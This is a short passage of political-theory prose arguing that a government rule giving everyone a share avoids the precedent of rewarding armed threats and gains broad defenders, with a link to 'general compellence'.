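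A general rule that gave everyone a share would avoid much of the problem of precedent, because a government could adopt it before anyone made a threat and people would not need weapons to qualify. Everyone who received a share would also have a reason to defend the rule, so the promise might last longer than one made to a single frightening group. Fear of what excluded people might do could be one reason to adopt the rule, as general compellence would predict. But it would be a poor way for one group to win special treatment, because it would protect that group's share only as long as people without weapons received one too.
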